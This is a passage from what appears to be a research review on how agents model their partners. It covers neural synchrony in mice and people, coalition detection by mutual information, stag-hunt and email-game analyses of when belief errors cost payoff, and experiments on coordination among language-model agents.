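Researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two mice simultaneously while the animals interacted freely. They searched for pairs of directions, one in each brain's activity, along which activity rose and fell together as closely as possible. They called the directions that matched more closely than expected by chance the *shared subspace*, and the remaining activity the *unique subspace*. The shared part made up about 30% of the variation in neurons that inhibit others, but only about 5% in neurons that excite others. The shared part vanished when a divider separated the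 mice, and activity in mice from different pairs showed no correlation above chance.

The shared part also contained information about the partner's behaviour, including movements that the two animals did not coordinate. It was larger in pairs that fought more, so strong synchrony is not a sign of cooperation, at least in mice. The researchers suggest that fighting requires close attention to the other animal.

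The artificial agents were two recurrent networks that shared no weights. An "explorer" earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and a "chaser" also earned rewards for colliding with the explorer. As they learned to interact, they developed a shared subspace. Agents rewarded only for exploring developed almost no shared subspace, even when they could see each other, so seeing the same surroundings was not enough to produce one.

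The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared directions from the chaser's activity just before it chose each move. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen variation had no significant effect.

This is the best evidence that an agent uses the activity it shares with its partner, but it is less clear what that activity represents. A chaser has to know the explorer's position and movement, which the explorer's own network also tracks. Removing the shared directions may simply have deprived the chaser of that information. The experiment doesn't show that the chaser represented anything about the explorer's internal state.

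The same group has since studied cooperation in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* reports that mice and artificial agents developed similar strategies and similar neural representations.

### Real pairs and random pairs

Research on people offers a stricter control for shared input. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment*, recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 24 pairs of people sitting back to back. Each pair first agreed on a way to sort 16 shapes into four groups, for instance by contrast and line thickness. They then sorted the shapes separately and repeatedly, and received feedback as a pair.

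For each person, the researchers made a table of how differently the brain responded to each pair of shapes, then correlated the two partners' tables. This method is close to CKA, and it also depends on both people seeing the same things. They chose it because earlier work had found that ordinary measures of brain synchrony hardly changed when two people looked at different objects.

They then repeated the analysis on *pseudo-pairs*, which matched people who had seen the same shapes in the same order but had never worked together. From 45 to 180 milliseconds after a shape appeared, pseudo-pairs were as closely aligned as real ones, so that early alignment came from seeing the same shape. Real pairs were more closely aligned than pseudo-pairs only later, in several periods between 185 and 425 milliseconds.

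To test whether the later difference came from the sorting rule, the researchers made a second set of pseudo-pairs from people who had independently chosen the same rule, which was possible for 16 of the 24 pairs. Real pairs were again more closely aligned at some points, and for longer in the second half of the experiment. The researchers attribute this to the shared feedback and to conversations during breaks. The effect did not carry over to a task in which the groups were irrelevant.

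Researchers could apply the same control to language models. Zhang and colleagues ran their 450 scenarios three times with different random seeds, so the recordings for pseudo-pairs may already exist. Each pseudo-pair would combine one agent's activations from the first run of a scenario with its partner's from the second, with the same characters, goals and turn number. Any synchrony in these pairs would come from the scenario, so additional synchrony in the real pairs would come from what the two agents told each other.

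A second set of pseudo-pairs could combine agents from different runs that reached the same agreement, such as the same price for a television. Even if real pairs still scored higher, the agents might have picked up the same mistake from each other. For example, two agents that convince each other that a key is in the right-hand drawer will be closely aligned even if the key is somewhere else.

### Finding groups among many agents

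With more than two agents, researchers may want to know which ones form a group. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for *coalitions*, which they define as agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of the rest. They measure the dependence between agents *i* and *j* by mutual information:

$$I(H_i;H_j)=H(H_i)+H(H_j)-H(H_i,H_j)$$

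Each *H* in parentheses is an agent's hidden state, and the *H* outside stands for entropy, or uncertainty. The result is how much one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. These values become the strengths of the links in a network of agents, and the method looks for the best place to cut the network in two:

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)}+\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

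The cut is the total strength of the links between groups *A* and *B*. The volume of a group is the sum of its members' link strengths. Taking volume into account stops the method from splitting off a single weakly connected agent.

Suppose four agents have links of strength 0.5 between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, and links of strength 0.1 between all other pairs. Separating 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 cuts four weak links and gives 0.4/1.4 + 0.4/1.4 = 0.57. Separating agent 1 from the rest gives 0.7/0.7 + 0.7/2.1 = 1.33, so the first division is better. Checking every division would take too long in a large network, so Berg and colleagues use an approximation based on the eigenvectors of a matrix of the links. They can divide each group again in the same way.

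The method was tested on twelve small agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Agents earned more when they chose the same action as the others in their group, and received a bonus for matching the other member of their pair. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs and found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards soon recovered, but the links between hidden states changed to match the new groups.

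Berg and colleagues also show how shared inputs can produce a false coalition. They trained twelve agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed programs. Agents that copied the same program chose the same action 98.4% of the time, although they had never interacted. When each agent received a different random input, the links within the apparent groups were only 1.01 times as strong as the links between them. When all the agents received the same input, three clear groups appeared.

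This problem may affect their main result too. In the game with twelve agents, each group's members received the same target as part of their input, and each pair also shared another target. Each network computed its hidden state from its input alone, and the agents exchanged no messages. After training, any dependence between their hidden states must have come from the inputs they shared. The method recovered the groups correctly, but may have done so by detecting which agents received the same targets.

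In the language model test, Qwen3-0.6B read short descriptions of four people, and the researchers treated its activations at each name as if they came from a separate agent. The method found the two teams in all five sets of prompts, even when the text mentioned only who worked with whom. When the stated teams conflicted with the described interactions, its groupings matched the stated teams. The test shows how a single model represents groups it reads about, so it resembles the earlier probes for the beliefs of characters in stories.

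Mutual information is the same in both directions, so even when two agents interact, a high value would not show which agent had a model of the other, or whether that model was correct.

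## When an error about the partner changes what an agent does

An observer can be wrong about its partner and still make the same choice it would have made with a correct model. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to tell which errors change the observer's choice.

### The stag hunt

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare without seeing the other's choice. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4 points. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts a hare always gets 3. If the partner hunts the stag with probability *p*, the observer gets 4*p* on average by hunting it too, so the stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.75.

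Suppose *p* is actually 0.8, so stag is worth 3.2 and hare is worth 3. The table compares three observers, each of which chooses the option it estimates is worth more.

| Observer's estimate of *p* | Distance from 0.8 | KL divergence (nats) | Choice | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hare | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 | Stag | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.36 | Hare | 0.2 |

The estimate of 0.70 is the most accurate by either measure, but it lowers the agent's payoff as much as the estimate of 0.10 does. The estimate of 0.99 doesn't lower it, because stag is the right choice at both 0.8 and 0.99.

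These results depend on the payoffs. If a hare were worth 3.5, the threshold would be 0.875 and hunting hare would be the right choice. The observer who estimated 0.70 would choose correctly, while the one who estimated 0.99 would hunt stag and lose 0.3.

### When both agents err

A real partner also chooses, and its choice depends on its own model of the observer. Suppose a probe measures a 0.8 inclination to hunt stag early in each agent's reasoning. Each agent then estimates the other's inclination and picks the best response to that estimate.

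| Estimates of the other's inclination | Choices | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | Both stag | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| One 0.70, the other 0.8 | Hare and stag | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Both 0.70 | Both hare | 3 and 3 | 6 |

The error that led to a loss of 0.2 against a fixed partner now causes the pair to lose 5 if one agent makes it and 2 if both do. Correcting just one of two mistaken agents would therefore increase the pair's loss from 2 to 5. When only one agent errs, most of the loss falls on the agent that judged its partner's inclination correctly.

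If researchers score each of the two mistaken agents against the other's final action, they will find no lost payoff, because hunting hare is the best response to a partner that hunts hare. They will find the loss only if they compare the agents' payoffs with what the pair could have earned by hunting stag together.

Errors can also help. If both inclinations were 0.5, two accurate agents would hunt hare and get 3 each. If each overestimated the other at 0.8, both would hunt stag and get 4. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, allow for such gains, which can arise when the other agent's model is also wrong. They expect the gains to fade as the agents learn about each other, but in the stag hunt each agent would see the other hunt stag, which would support its overestimate.

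### Weighting errors by lost payoff

For a partner whose behaviour is fixed, the lost payoff is

$$L(q,p)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim p}\big[u(a,b)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim p}\big[u(a^*(q),b)\big]$$

Here *p* is the partner's actual distribution over its actions *b*, *q* is the observer's model of it, *u* is the observer's payoff, and *a\**(*q*) is the action that would be best if *q* were correct. This loss, unlike the belief-action gap, arises when an agent acts on a wrong belief.

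In the stag hunt, the loss is 4|*p* − 0.75| if *p* and *q* lie on opposite sides of 0.75, and zero otherwise. It never exceeds 4|*p* − *q*|, because a loss occurs only when 0.75 lies between *p* and *q*. An accurate model of a fixed partner therefore guarantees a small loss, but an inaccurate model can also lead to little or no loss.

Researchers who don't know what decisions an observer will face can average the loss over every possible threshold *c* between 0 and 1. If they measure the loss at each threshold as |*p* − *c*| and give all thresholds equal weight, the result is the squared error:

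$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}2\,|p-c|\,dc=(p-q)^2$$

Weighting each threshold by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead of 2 gives the KL divergence. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives the matching results for forecasts of yes-or-no events, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the general form to a 1989 theorem by Schervish. So the usual accuracy scores are also payoff losses averaged over many hypothetical games. The KL divergence gives most weight to games with thresholds near 0 or 1, which is why the harmless estimate of 0.99 scores so badly. When researchers know the game, they should use its actual threshold.

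Calibration error can also be measured in payoffs. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much more a decision-maker would have earned by first adjusting the forecasts to match the observed frequencies. Suppose an observer says 0.9 in episodes where the partner hunts stag 75% of the time. If a hare is worth 3, stag and hare have the same expected payoff, so the overconfidence does no harm. If a hare is worth 3.2, the overconfidence lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 per episode. For an observer whose future tasks are unknown, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes taking the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

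Lost payoff can also show which facts about a partner are worth representing. Pynadath and Marsella simulated a school bully who has to predict how a teacher will punish him. They started with 66 possible models of the teacher, which differed in how much she cared about each of three students, and tried them on 66 types of bully. Merging the models that led the teacher to behave the same way left 4 or 5, depending on the bully. Merging those that the bully could confuse without losing payoff left 2 to 4. Seven types of bully needed only one model if they accepted a 10% loss, so they hardly needed to model the teacher. For 14 types, a single model was not enough even with a tolerance of 100%.

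Researchers could do the same calculation before they train a probe. If no value of a variable would change the observer's best choice, an error about that variable can't explain a bad decision by an observer that chooses the best action given its beliefs.

### Correct partner models and bad outcomes

Accurate partner models don't guarantee a good outcome either. In Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), a player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other player's actions, and a player knows something if it assigns it a probability of 1. They prove that if two players both know the game's payoffs, that they are both rational, and what both conjectures are, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

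To prove this, suppose Colin thinks that Rowena might hunt stag. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture about what he will do, and he knows that she will choose whatever is best given both. Stag must therefore be a best response to her conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action that either player thinks the other might take, so their conjectures form an equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, only three pairs of conjectures meet these conditions: both players are certain the other will hunt stag, both are certain the other will hunt hare, or both give the other exactly a 0.75 probability of hunting stag. Two players who each put that probability at 0.8 can't meet the conditions, because a rational player with that conjecture always hunts stag, so a partner who knew about the conjecture would raise their own estimate to 1.

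The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. Two hunters who are each certain that the other will hunt hare are both right, and they each get 3 instead of 4. In experiments, people reach both equilibria. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight experiments with 970 people. Three of the experiments included games equivalent to this one. In the eighth round of those games, 56% of players hunted stag on average, but the rate ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others.

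The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the players' actions will match. If a player believes the other will hunt stag with probability 0.75, stag and hare are equally good, so either choice is rational. If both players independently hunted stag 75% of the time, they would choose differently in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of hunts, even though each had an exactly correct model of the other.

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary. Players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing little about each other, so successful coordination is weak evidence of accurate partner models. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. Any differences in the players' beliefs must come only from differences in their information, and their conjectures must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows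 them, and so on.

### Errors that never come to light

Many beliefs about a partner concern situations that never arise. Suppose the observer now moves first. If it hunts hare, both agents hunt hare and get 3. If it sets out for the stag, the partner sees this and decides whether to join. The observer thinks there is only a 20% chance that the partner is the kind that joins, so it hunts hare every day. But the partner would always join. Each agent therefore gets 1 less per day than it could, and the observer never sees anything that contradicts its belief.

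Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens in play. They may be wrong about what the other players would do in situations that play never reaches, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to be right about those situations too.

Whether such an error survives depends on its direction. An observer that wrongly expected its partner to join would set out for the stag, get nothing, and learn from it. If a false belief stops the observer from setting out, the observer never sees evidence against it. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which the evidence even seems to support the false belief. An international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally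 one country refuses and its investors move to the other, so the agency concludes that refusing yields welfare of 0, compared with 3.3 for granting a monopoly. If both countries refused, the investors would have no better place to go, and welfare would be 4 in each country.

The observer can correct its error only by trying for the stag. It loses 3 if the partner stays away and gains 1 if the partner joins. It puts the chance of joining at 20%, so it expects an average loss of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. A success would also add 1 to every later hunt. By the observer's estimate, the attempt is worthwhile only if more than 11 hunts remain afterwards, so an agent running a short task would have no reason to try.

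An observer could work out that the partner would join, without any experiment, if it knew that the partner gets 4 by joining and 3 by staying away and trusted the partner to act on those payoffs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter equilibrium based on this kind of reasoning. In one of its examples, two players hold opposite beliefs about what a third would do. Both avoid giving the third player a turn, so neither finds out who is wrong. Knowing the third player's payoffs rules out this disagreement in some versions of the game but not in others.

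A hidden error can also be harmless until circumstances change. Suppose hunting hare yields 3.8, which puts the threshold at 95%. The observer gives its partner a 90% chance of joining the stag hunt, though the partner never would. It therefore hunts hare, which is the right choice despite the error. If hares become scarce and hunting them yields only 2, the observer will hunt stag and get nothing. A change of partner can have the same effect if the observer's belief was true of the old partner but is false of the new one.

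Researchers could look for these errors before anything goes wrong, but the partner's activations may not show what it would do. A partner that has never had to decide whether to join may not have worked that out. If the partner is artificial, researchers can copy it, put the copy in the situation and see how it acts.

### When second-order beliefs are not enough

So far, both hunters have known that there is a stag to hunt. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) examined a case where only one player learns this kind of fact and has to pass it on. In a version with the stag hunt's payoffs, there is a stag on half of all days, and only the observer can see whether there is one. If there is, the observer's computer sends a message to the partner's computer, which confirms receipt. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting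 lost, which ends the exchange. The agents then choose, knowing only what their own computers sent and received.

1. If there is no stag, the observer hunts hare.
2. A partner that received no message concludes that there is almost certainly no stag, and hunts hare.
3. Suppose the observer's computer sent a message but received no confirmation. Either the message got lost (1%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). The chance that the partner knows about the stag is therefore 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%. This is below 75%, so the observer hunts hare.
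4. Suppose the partner's computer confirmed the message but heard nothing back. By the same calculation, there is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation got lost, which would put the observer in the position described in step 3. The partner hunts hare too.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. After ten have arrived, both agents know about the stag, and each knows that the other knows, but both still hunt hare. Probes of their first- and second-order beliefs about the stag would find no mistake, and each agent would correctly predict what its partner does. Uncertainty several levels further up keeps them from hunting the stag.

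The argument assumes that both agents follow the chain of reasoning to its end. An agent that simply expects its partner to hunt stag after a few confirmations will hunt stag too once enough have arrived. Agents that reason less deeply could therefore do better here.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that players can also coordinate if a mediator informs both of them and messages seldom fail. With the payoffs used here, suppose the mediator writes to each hunter separately and 1% of the messages get lost. A hunter who receives a message can be 99% sure that the other received one too, well above the 75% needed. For two AI agents, a notice that both of them read may thus help more than a long exchange of confirmations.

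### Predictions an experiment could test

Suppose researchers steer an observer's estimate of how likely its partner is to hunt stag, while the partner keeps hunting stag 80% of the time. Moving the estimate from 0.78 to 0.72 should change the observer's choice more than moving it from 0.99 to 0.80. If a hare is worth 3.5 instead of 3, the sensitive region should move from around 0.75 to around 0.875. Language models choose with some randomness, so the change in choice may be gradual. If the observer's choices don't change, researchers could state the partner's probability in the prompt. If the observer responds to the stated probability, it may not use the representation that the researchers steered. If it ignores the stated probability too, it isn't choosing by expected payoff.

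Agents may not make errors less often when those errors lose them more payoff. In *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, a larger reward for choosing the better action did not change how often people chose each action, as long as the relative riskiness of the two actions stayed the same. The size of the lost payoff may therefore be a poor predictor of how likely an agent is to make an error.

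When two agents underestimate each other, correcting one agent's model of its partner should lower their joint payoff, but correcting both models should raise it. Researchers who correct only one could wrongly conclude that accuracy is harmful.

When the observer moves first and the pair plays repeatedly, overestimates of the partner's willingness to join should shrink, but underestimates should persist. The underestimates should not show up in the observer's predictions of what actually happens, but they should show up when researchers run a copy of the partner in the untried situation. Showing the observer its partner's payoffs should remove some of the underestimates.

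In the message game, agents that reason deeply should hunt stag more often after one shared notice than after ten private confirmations, even if probes find the same first- and second-order beliefs in both conditions. If the agents do equally well in both, they are probably not reasoning deeply enough for beliefs above the second order to matter.

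## Whether wrong partner models predict failed coordination

Suppose researchers find that pairs fail at a task more often when the observer is wrong about its partner. This correlation wouldn't show that the errors cause the failures, because a long, confusing conversation could cause both. To test for a causal link, the researchers could tell the observer what its partner believes and see whether the pair does better. But this adds information to the prompt, and the observer may ignore it or use it for something else. The most direct test would be to change the partner model inside the observer's network and leave everything else unchanged.

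The published evidence is mixed, and most of it is correlational or comes from changing the information that agents receive. Li and colleagues found only a weak link between accurate partner models and good deals in their negotiations. Synchrony correlates with performance but doesn't measure how accurate partner models are.

### Explaining failures after the fact

The weakest evidence comes from reading transcripts of failed runs and naming a cause. MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, has a category called "inter-agent misalignment" for agents that don't correctly track each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. Because these labels are inferred from transcripts, they are not a reliable count of wrong partner models.

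*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) coded 242 runs for whether an agent had failed to take another agent's role, belief or intention into account. A run counted only if that role, belief or intention was identifiable, the transcript showed what a better action would have been, and Ishfaq and Melo could write a clear question and answer about it. Only 39 runs (16%) met all these criteria. In one, a Spotify agent asked for an access token and a supervisor agent gave it an account password. Many of the rejected runs contained repeated prompts, endless loops or conflicting settings. Ishfaq and Melo had already excluded another 258 runs in which the other agent was a program that only executed code, so it had no beliefs for the acting agent to get wrong.

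The 16% is not the share of failures that wrong partner models cause, because a run with a real partner-model error but an unclear transcript would fail the test. The rate varied widely by source. In MetaGPT, a framework that simulates a software company, 28 of 53 runs with GPT-4o passed, but none of 86 with CodeLlama did. Ishfaq and Melo classified only runs that already carried the misalignment label, so their figures can't show how often agents misjudge each other and still succeed.

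Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game in which success depends on knowing what the partner doesn't know. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

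- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows, the surgeon will probably choose "scalpel", and the tailor should anticipate this.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "bicycle".

Game theorists call such a choice a *Schelling point*, an option that each player picks because it expects the other to pick it. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models reached the expected word in only 20–30% of games with one-sided knowledge, and in 30% or fewer when neither player knew. (Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about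 6% of games.)

With one-sided knowledge, failures mostly came from the informed player, who chose its own word or the shared one. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the reasoning from failed games in this condition, it most often found that a player had misstated or ignored what the other knew. This fits the idea that wrong partner models cause miscoordination, but in many failed games, the players had described both sides' knowledge correctly. Some weaker models also reached the expected word with reasoning that contradicted the prompt.

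These results are tentative because Rocca and colleagues have not yet compared the reviewer's labels with human ones, and they ran only ten games for each combination of model, knowledge and prompt. Both players were also copies of the same model, which makes projection more likely to succeed.

### Matching beliefs and successful misunderstandings

In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) tracked belief mismatch and success together in a simulation where two agents move through a small maze and have to press the same button, red or blue. The agents send no messages, but each watches where the other goes. Each agent assigns probabilities to what the pair will do, such as "both press red", so its belief about the goal includes a prediction about its partner. The researchers measured mismatch as the KL divergence between the two agents' beliefs over 15 trials, averaged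 over 100 runs.

The divergence started low because both agents gave each button a probability of 50%, and success was low too. The divergence then rose as the agents formed different guesses, and fell as they settled on one colour. After that, they succeeded almost every time.

Low divergence between the agents' beliefs occurred with both the worst and the best performance. Divergence is zero when both agents are undecided and also when both are certain of red. The undecided agents will match only half the time if each picks a button at random, while the certain agents will always match. Researchers who want to predict success from belief mismatch should therefore also measure how certain the agents are.

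Agents can also coordinate perfectly while misunderstanding each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) made simulated agents invent a set of signals. In each round, the sender sees red or green and sends a signal. The receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Only one action is right for each colour, and both agents get the same reward. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the colour, and neither is told which action goes with which colour.

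Suppose the switch should be open for red and closed for green. Agent A says "ba" when it sees red, but closes the switch when it hears "ba". Agent B says "ba" when it sees green, but opens the switch when it hears "ba". If A sees red and says "ba", B opens the switch, which is right. If B sees green and says "ba", A closes the switch, which is also right. They never fail, although they respond to "ba" in opposite ways.

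Kondylidis and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Each run had 10,000 rounds of learning before they changed which agents could interact, and 10,000 after. They counted the sender's intent as met if the receiver responded to the signal as the sender would have.

| Agents at first | Reward before the change (maximum 1) | Sender's intent met | Change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
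| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, who all interact | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 50% | Those two start interacting | 0.71 |

In the example, the third agent hears "ba" from A for red and from B for green, so no single response is right for both. Pairs that had learned the same interpretation of the signals adapted to the third agent, but pairs with opposite interpretations generally did not.

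Such a misunderstanding can't persist among three agents who all interact. B and C must both respond correctly to A's signals, so they must respond to each signal in the same way. For the same reason, A and C must respond alike to B's signals. All three therefore share one interpretation.

The agents in this study have no explicit partner models. An agent would be wrong about its partner only if it assumed that the partner responds to signals as the agent itself does. Still, the results show how agents in a stable pair could have badly wrong models of each other without failing, and then fail with a new partner. Such errors could look harmless in a study that never changes the partners.

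### Giving agents better information

Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by changing what agents know about each other. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, did this in PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes. A robot and a simulated human work together, each controlled by its own language model, and they can't send each other messages. The researchers switched three things on or off:

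- Each agent could see what its partner was doing, such as walking or picking up an apple, when they were in the same room.
- The agents could pool their knowledge of where objects were, also only in the same room.
- Each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

They ran all eight combinations with four models on 1,000 tasks each. Seeing the partner reduced the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and by three or four percentage points for the two Llama models. Success rates barely changed. Part of the benefit may not come from knowing about the partner, because this setting also showed each agent the objects its partner could see at that moment.

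Pooling knowledge about objects made Gemini and DeepSeek finish about a quarter sooner, again with little effect on success. But it lowered the success rate of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 60.9% to 54.3%. The researchers suspect that this model failed to infer why objects had moved, because the shared information didn't show that the partner had moved them. When the model could also see its partner, its success rate was 62.3%.

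Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, went further and removed almost all errors about the partner, at least by their own measure. In their negotiation game, two models share a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular mixtures of them. Each model sends up to five messages, then both buy at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Each model could find the best joint allocation when working alone with full information.

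In 720 games of four rounds each, a judge model found misunderstandings about the partner in 21.4% of rounds. These misunderstandings were more common in rounds where the pair asked for too much, but this is only a correlation. The researchers then ran another 120 games with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and listed everyone's projects in both agents' prompts.

| Share of rounds, unless stated otherwise | Private projects | All projects visible |
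|---|---|---|
| Misunderstandings about the partner | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Asked for more than existed | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Average joint reward, as a share of the best possible | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Reached the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor allocations that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The misunderstandings nearly disappeared and the agents earned somewhat more, but they did not find the best outcome any more often. They also became much more likely to stick with a poor allocation. So wrong partner models seem to explain some of the lost reward in this game, but not most of the failures to reach the best outcome. However, the judge that flagged misunderstandings agreed only moderately with human readers, and it may have found less to flag once everyone's projects were in the prompt.

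In some games, one agent proposed a split, the other accepted, and the first then worked out its purchases from scratch and bought something else. The second agent's model of its partner may have been right when they agreed and wrong by the time they bought. In that case, researchers who probed the agents only at the end of the conversation would miss the error, so they should also probe them at the moment of purchase.

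### Correct probabilities and unreliable messages

Even an exact description of the partner may not lead to better decisions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check its work, help it or take over. The rules state how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. The strongest of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios.

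In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden state. They compared the models' decisions with and without these probabilities, keeping the preceding actions and feedback the same.

| Model | Decisions compared | Wrong without the probabilities | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 59 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

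Each model made only one more correct decision overall, although GPT-6 Luna's decisions changed between right and wrong in 12% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 24%. Some of these changes may be chance, because Chu and Huang ran each condition only once. In the poker study by Wang and colleagues, rerunning the same decisions changed 15–29% of them.

The other scenarios show that a model can respond to evidence about its partner and still choose badly. In one, the cheapest policy is to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeds and switch to a performance contract after it fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to add protection after a failure, but they paid for too much of it in both cases.

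Models also tested partners when the information wasn't worth the cost. In one scenario, a test costs 0.30 and lowers the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, but six of the seven models used it. Chu and Huang counted 108 unnecessary tests across all models, 61 of which would have been useless even at no cost. In those 61, either no result could have changed the best action or the change would have saved nothing, for example when an estimate moves without crossing a payoff threshold.

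Agents usually learn about their partners from messages. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compared pairs that tell each other only their preferred action with pairs that exchange probabilities. In a simple version of their theoretical example, Alice knows clues 1 and 3, and Bob knows clue 2. Each clue *b* is either +1 or −1, and the probability that "yes" is the right answer is

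$$p=0.5+0.20\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Suppose the clues are +1, −1 and +1. Then *p* is 0.45, so "no" is the better answer. If they exchange only actions, Alice says "yes", because her first clue alone gives 0.70 and the later terms average out. Bob's clue lowers this to 0.55, so he says "yes" too. Alice learns nothing from his answer, because he would also have said "yes" with the opposite clue. They agree on the wrong answer, as they do for a quarter of all clue combinations. If they exchange probabilities, Alice hears 0.55, works out that Bob's clue is −1, and gets 0.45.

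This works only if Alice reads Bob's number correctly. Suppose Bob understates his own evidence and shifts his estimate towards what Alice has just said, so he reports 0.725. An accurate report would have been either 0.55 or 0.85. Since 0.725 is closer to 0.85, Alice infers the wrong clue and becomes 95% sure of "yes".

Shi and colleagues corrected such distortions by using past conversations to learn what each report implied about the right answer, given the previous report. They tested language models in a maze where each agent saw only part of the map. Probabilities stated by the models were often no better than stated actions, but corrected probabilities consistently led to better decisions. The corrected messages gave each agent more information about the maze and may also have improved its picture of its partner. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

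### Telling agents to think about their partner

Szlatincsán and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when instructed to predict their partner's next action. The table shows how the instruction changed the success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | No shared information | Objects only | Partner's actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.9 | +1.9 | −2.2 | −5.1 |
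| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −5.2 | −2.4 |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. But if the instruction had no effect, the probability of a result this one-sided would be about 0.0005.

The predictions' measured accuracy depends on the scoring. The two agents plan at different times, so the partner is usually in the middle of an action when the observer predicts its next one. Suppose the partner is a robot carrying a cup to a table, where it will put the cup down. Under lenient scoring, either "go to the table" or "put down the cup" counts as correct, while under strict scoring only "put down the cup" does. An observer that sees the robot walking can be marked correct under lenient scoring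 by naming the action already under way.

Strict scoring lowered accuracy in naming the type of action by more than a third on average, and the best model named the right type only about 35% of the time. In further tests with the Llama models, accuracy didn't exceed 46%, even though the agents knew where everything in the house was.

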